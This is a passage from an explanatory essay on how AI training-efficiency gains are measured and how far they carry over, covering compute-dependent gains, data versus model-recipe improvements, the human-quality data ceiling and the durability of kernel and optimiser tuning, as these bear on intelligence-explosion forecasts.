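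Davidson used this point in November 2026 to argue that scale would slow an intelligence explosion only slightly. In his hypothetical example, mixture of experts cuts compute by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. An analyst comparing models many years apart would credit mixture of experts with the full factor of 4. But AI companies probably compare each new model with their own recent methods, which already include mixture of experts, so only the latest increase in compute can inflate the result.

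His main example, also with invented numbers, is a company that triples its training compute between 2025 and 2026.

| Test of the 2026 methods | Compute used | Compute the 2025 methods would need | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 2026 scale | 3 × 10^25 | 10 × 10^25 | 3.3x |
| At 2025 scale | 1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5x |

The company would normally report the 3.3x figure, which Davidson rounds to 3x, but 2.5x is the right figure if compute stays fixed in the future. More frequent comparisons would narrow the difference, because compute grows less in a few months than in a year.

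Even this modest correction could matter if the return to research is near the threshold. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 2.5x is 76% of a gain of 3.3x, so the estimated return would fall by about a quarter. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 median of 1.2 would drop to 0.9. But that median already includes a large deduction for the loss of easy gains at new scales of hardware, so applying this correction as well may count part of the same effect twice.

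Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), published 11 weeks before Davidson's reply, treated this problem as more serious. It suggested that progress might be half as fast with constant training compute, which would halve the return to research and "could very plausibly block" an explosion. The group's notes on scale give a similar figure based on an earlier version of Gundlach's results, with efficiency doubling every 13 months at a fixed 10^18 operations and every seven months with growing compute. That comparison starts from the LSTM, which Davidson thinks exaggerates the effect. He asks companies to publish how their new methods perform at last year's scale, which could settle the matter.

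### Recognising a good idea in a small run

Davidson's correction concerns how to measure innovations that researchers have already found, but finding new ones with limited compute is a separate problem. An idea that would greatly improve a large training run may look mediocre in a small one. The opposite is also common. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

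It can be expensive to discover that a finding from small models doesn't hold for large ones. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended too little data for a given network size, partly because they had based their scaling laws on small models. Byrnes suggests that nobody corrected the mistake until 2022 because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and because exposing it required a series of expensive runs. An AI agent limited to five-minute experiments, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, would probably have missed it.

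Researchers can still learn a lot from small runs if they test an idea at several sizes and look at the trend. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper slope with tiny models, and an automated laboratory could repeat that procedure for thousands of ideas. But Kaplan's mistake came from the same kind of extrapolation, so the company would still need some large runs to check the ideas that did best in small ones.

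More compute also makes good ideas easier to spot. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would stand out today, because it might still beat an LSTM 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a well-built one. Larger runs may also make entirely new methods worthwhile. If an intelligence explosion began with far more compute than companies have now, there could therefore be more to discover than past progress suggests. But nobody knows what those methods would be, so the uncertainty runs in both directions.

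### Data against model design

Efficiency gains also come from better data, which Gundlach's experiments left out. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from data separately from those from model and training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's. They then trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, with up to 10^19 operations. They couldn't compare losses across datasets, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

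Over six years, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44x, or about 1.9x a year. Data contributed 1.5x a year and recipes 1.2x.

The early dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The latest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole internet and uses a trained classifier to predict which pages will improve a model. Adding the separate effects of data and recipes explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two gains were mostly independent. A better dataset therefore tends to keep its value when the network design changes, which makes it more durable than many improvements in code.

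Byrnes reached a similar split for Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2 at 1/600 of the cost. His rough guess is 8x from data, 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning methods and 2.5x from low-level optimisation. He chose these numbers to see whether plausible factors could explain the full reduction, so they are only weak confirmation of the split.

Both comparisons involve small models, and data quality may matter less for large ones. A small network has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one has room to learn almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run would have to repeat the same pages dozens of times. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filtering helps at low compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Evidence from larger runs also supports this.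 Gundlach and colleagues cite a study at 10^20 to 10^22 operations in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, although the researchers who ran it reported a 10x gain for their own dataset.

The value of better recipes, by contrast, probably grows with scale. Patel and Han think recipes mainly helped by making large runs possible, because they kept training stable and within memory. At the frontier, the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 could be much closer to 1 or even reversed.

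### Whether AI can improve data as readily as code

Greenblatt has pointed out that many past improvements in data were the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. An agent could change a filter, train a model on the result, check the score and try again. Patel and Han accept that this could make progress in data much faster.

Testing a new dataset is much slower than testing code, however, because it takes a training run, while an evaluator can time a new kernel in seconds. The scores are also noisy enough that Patel and Han had to repeat runs. A filter that works best on a small model may hurt a large one. So automating data work would take a lot of compute for experiments, and its gains would be harder to verify than those from a faster program that gives the same answers.

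A second difficulty is that the supply of good human data is finite. Better filters can only bring the average quality closer to that of the best text people have written. Forethought calls this limit the "human-quality ceiling", which also covers the data companies can get by paying experts to record their work. To get past the ceiling, AI would have to create examples better than any it had learned from. It could think for a long time about a problem and train its successor on the result, or build tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours of training. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, unlike most research decisions.

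Forethought expects the ceiling to slow progress once but not stop it from accelerating. If three successive advances would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and producing better data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each is still quicker than the last. This holds only if the percentage delay stays the same. If it grew from 20% to 50% to 100%, the advances would take 14.4, 13.5 and 13.5 months, and progress would no longer be accelerating by the third.

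Forethought argues that the handicap is small, since data in many fields has already come close to the ceiling, plausibly without a slowdown. This is reassuring for programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can replace human text in pretraining.

AI's own discoveries could also make it worse at research for a while. Today's models have learned so much about the Transformer because they were trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. If an AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and its successor would learn less about the new design than about the old one. A few papers by the inventor wouldn't be enough, because current models need far more examples than people do to learn something well.

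The company could have AI generate many worked examples, but this would take compute and might reduce quality, since models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. Forethought calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax" and thinks it will shrink once AI learns as efficiently as people. Until then, a company might reasonably pass over a better design because its AI is so much more skilled with the existing one.

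### Tuned kernels and general methods

A gain can also be lost when the thing it improved is no longer used. The rule AlphaEvolve found for Gemini's matrix kernel exploits details of a particular chip. It worked on matrix shapes that the search had not seen, so it could probably still be used after a modest change in the model, but a chip with a different memory layout would need a new rule. New hardware also creates new work. Byrnes imagines a chip that can calculate with less precise numbers. Engineers adapt the training code so that the model doesn't get worse, and costs fall by a factor of 1.3. An outsider would credit this saving to the chip, but the company would not have got it without the engineers' work.

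There is also a limit to how much such tuning can save. Byrnes guesses that it might make a hastily written program 20 times as fast, and a program that has already had many months of work perhaps 3 times as fast. Each new setup offers new room for savings, but the savings don't accumulate from one setup to the next.

Muon, the optimiser from the NanoGPT speedrun, needs little more than a network with matrices of parameters and a gradient for each. Nearly all current designs have these, so Muon could spread from a hobby contest to frontier models. Its code may need rewriting for a new chip, but the method stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of one older optimiser over another hardly changed with scale. They did not test Muon, but the result suggests that optimisers can be judged fairly well in small runs.

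General methods can become obsolete too. An improvement to the LSTM lost most of its value when developers switched to Transformers, even if it worked on every chip. Conversely, some kernels contain a general idea. FlashAttention, which made certain training setups three times as fast, avoids moving data to and from slow memory. Programmers can apply that principle to a new chip even if they have to rewrite the kernel.

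The share of a gain that carries over to each new generation makes a large difference over time. Suppose AI finds a 1% improvement in every generation, and a fixed share of all earlier improvements still works in the next one.

| Share that survives each generation | Total gain after ten generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Half | 2% | 2% |
| 90% | 6.5% | 10% |
| All | 10% | No limit |

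Even if 90% of the gains survive from one generation to the next, the total stops growing once the losses from old improvements equal the gains from new ones. An AI system that finds improvements every year may therefore produce no lasting growth, while a single durable method can keep helping for many generations.

Kernel work mainly carries over as the ability to do it again quickly. A company can then switch chips or try new designs more often, because each switch takes less work. But if its AI finds a better network design twice as often, the company must also redo its tuning twice as often, so part of the extra AI labour would go into restoring efficiency it had already reached.
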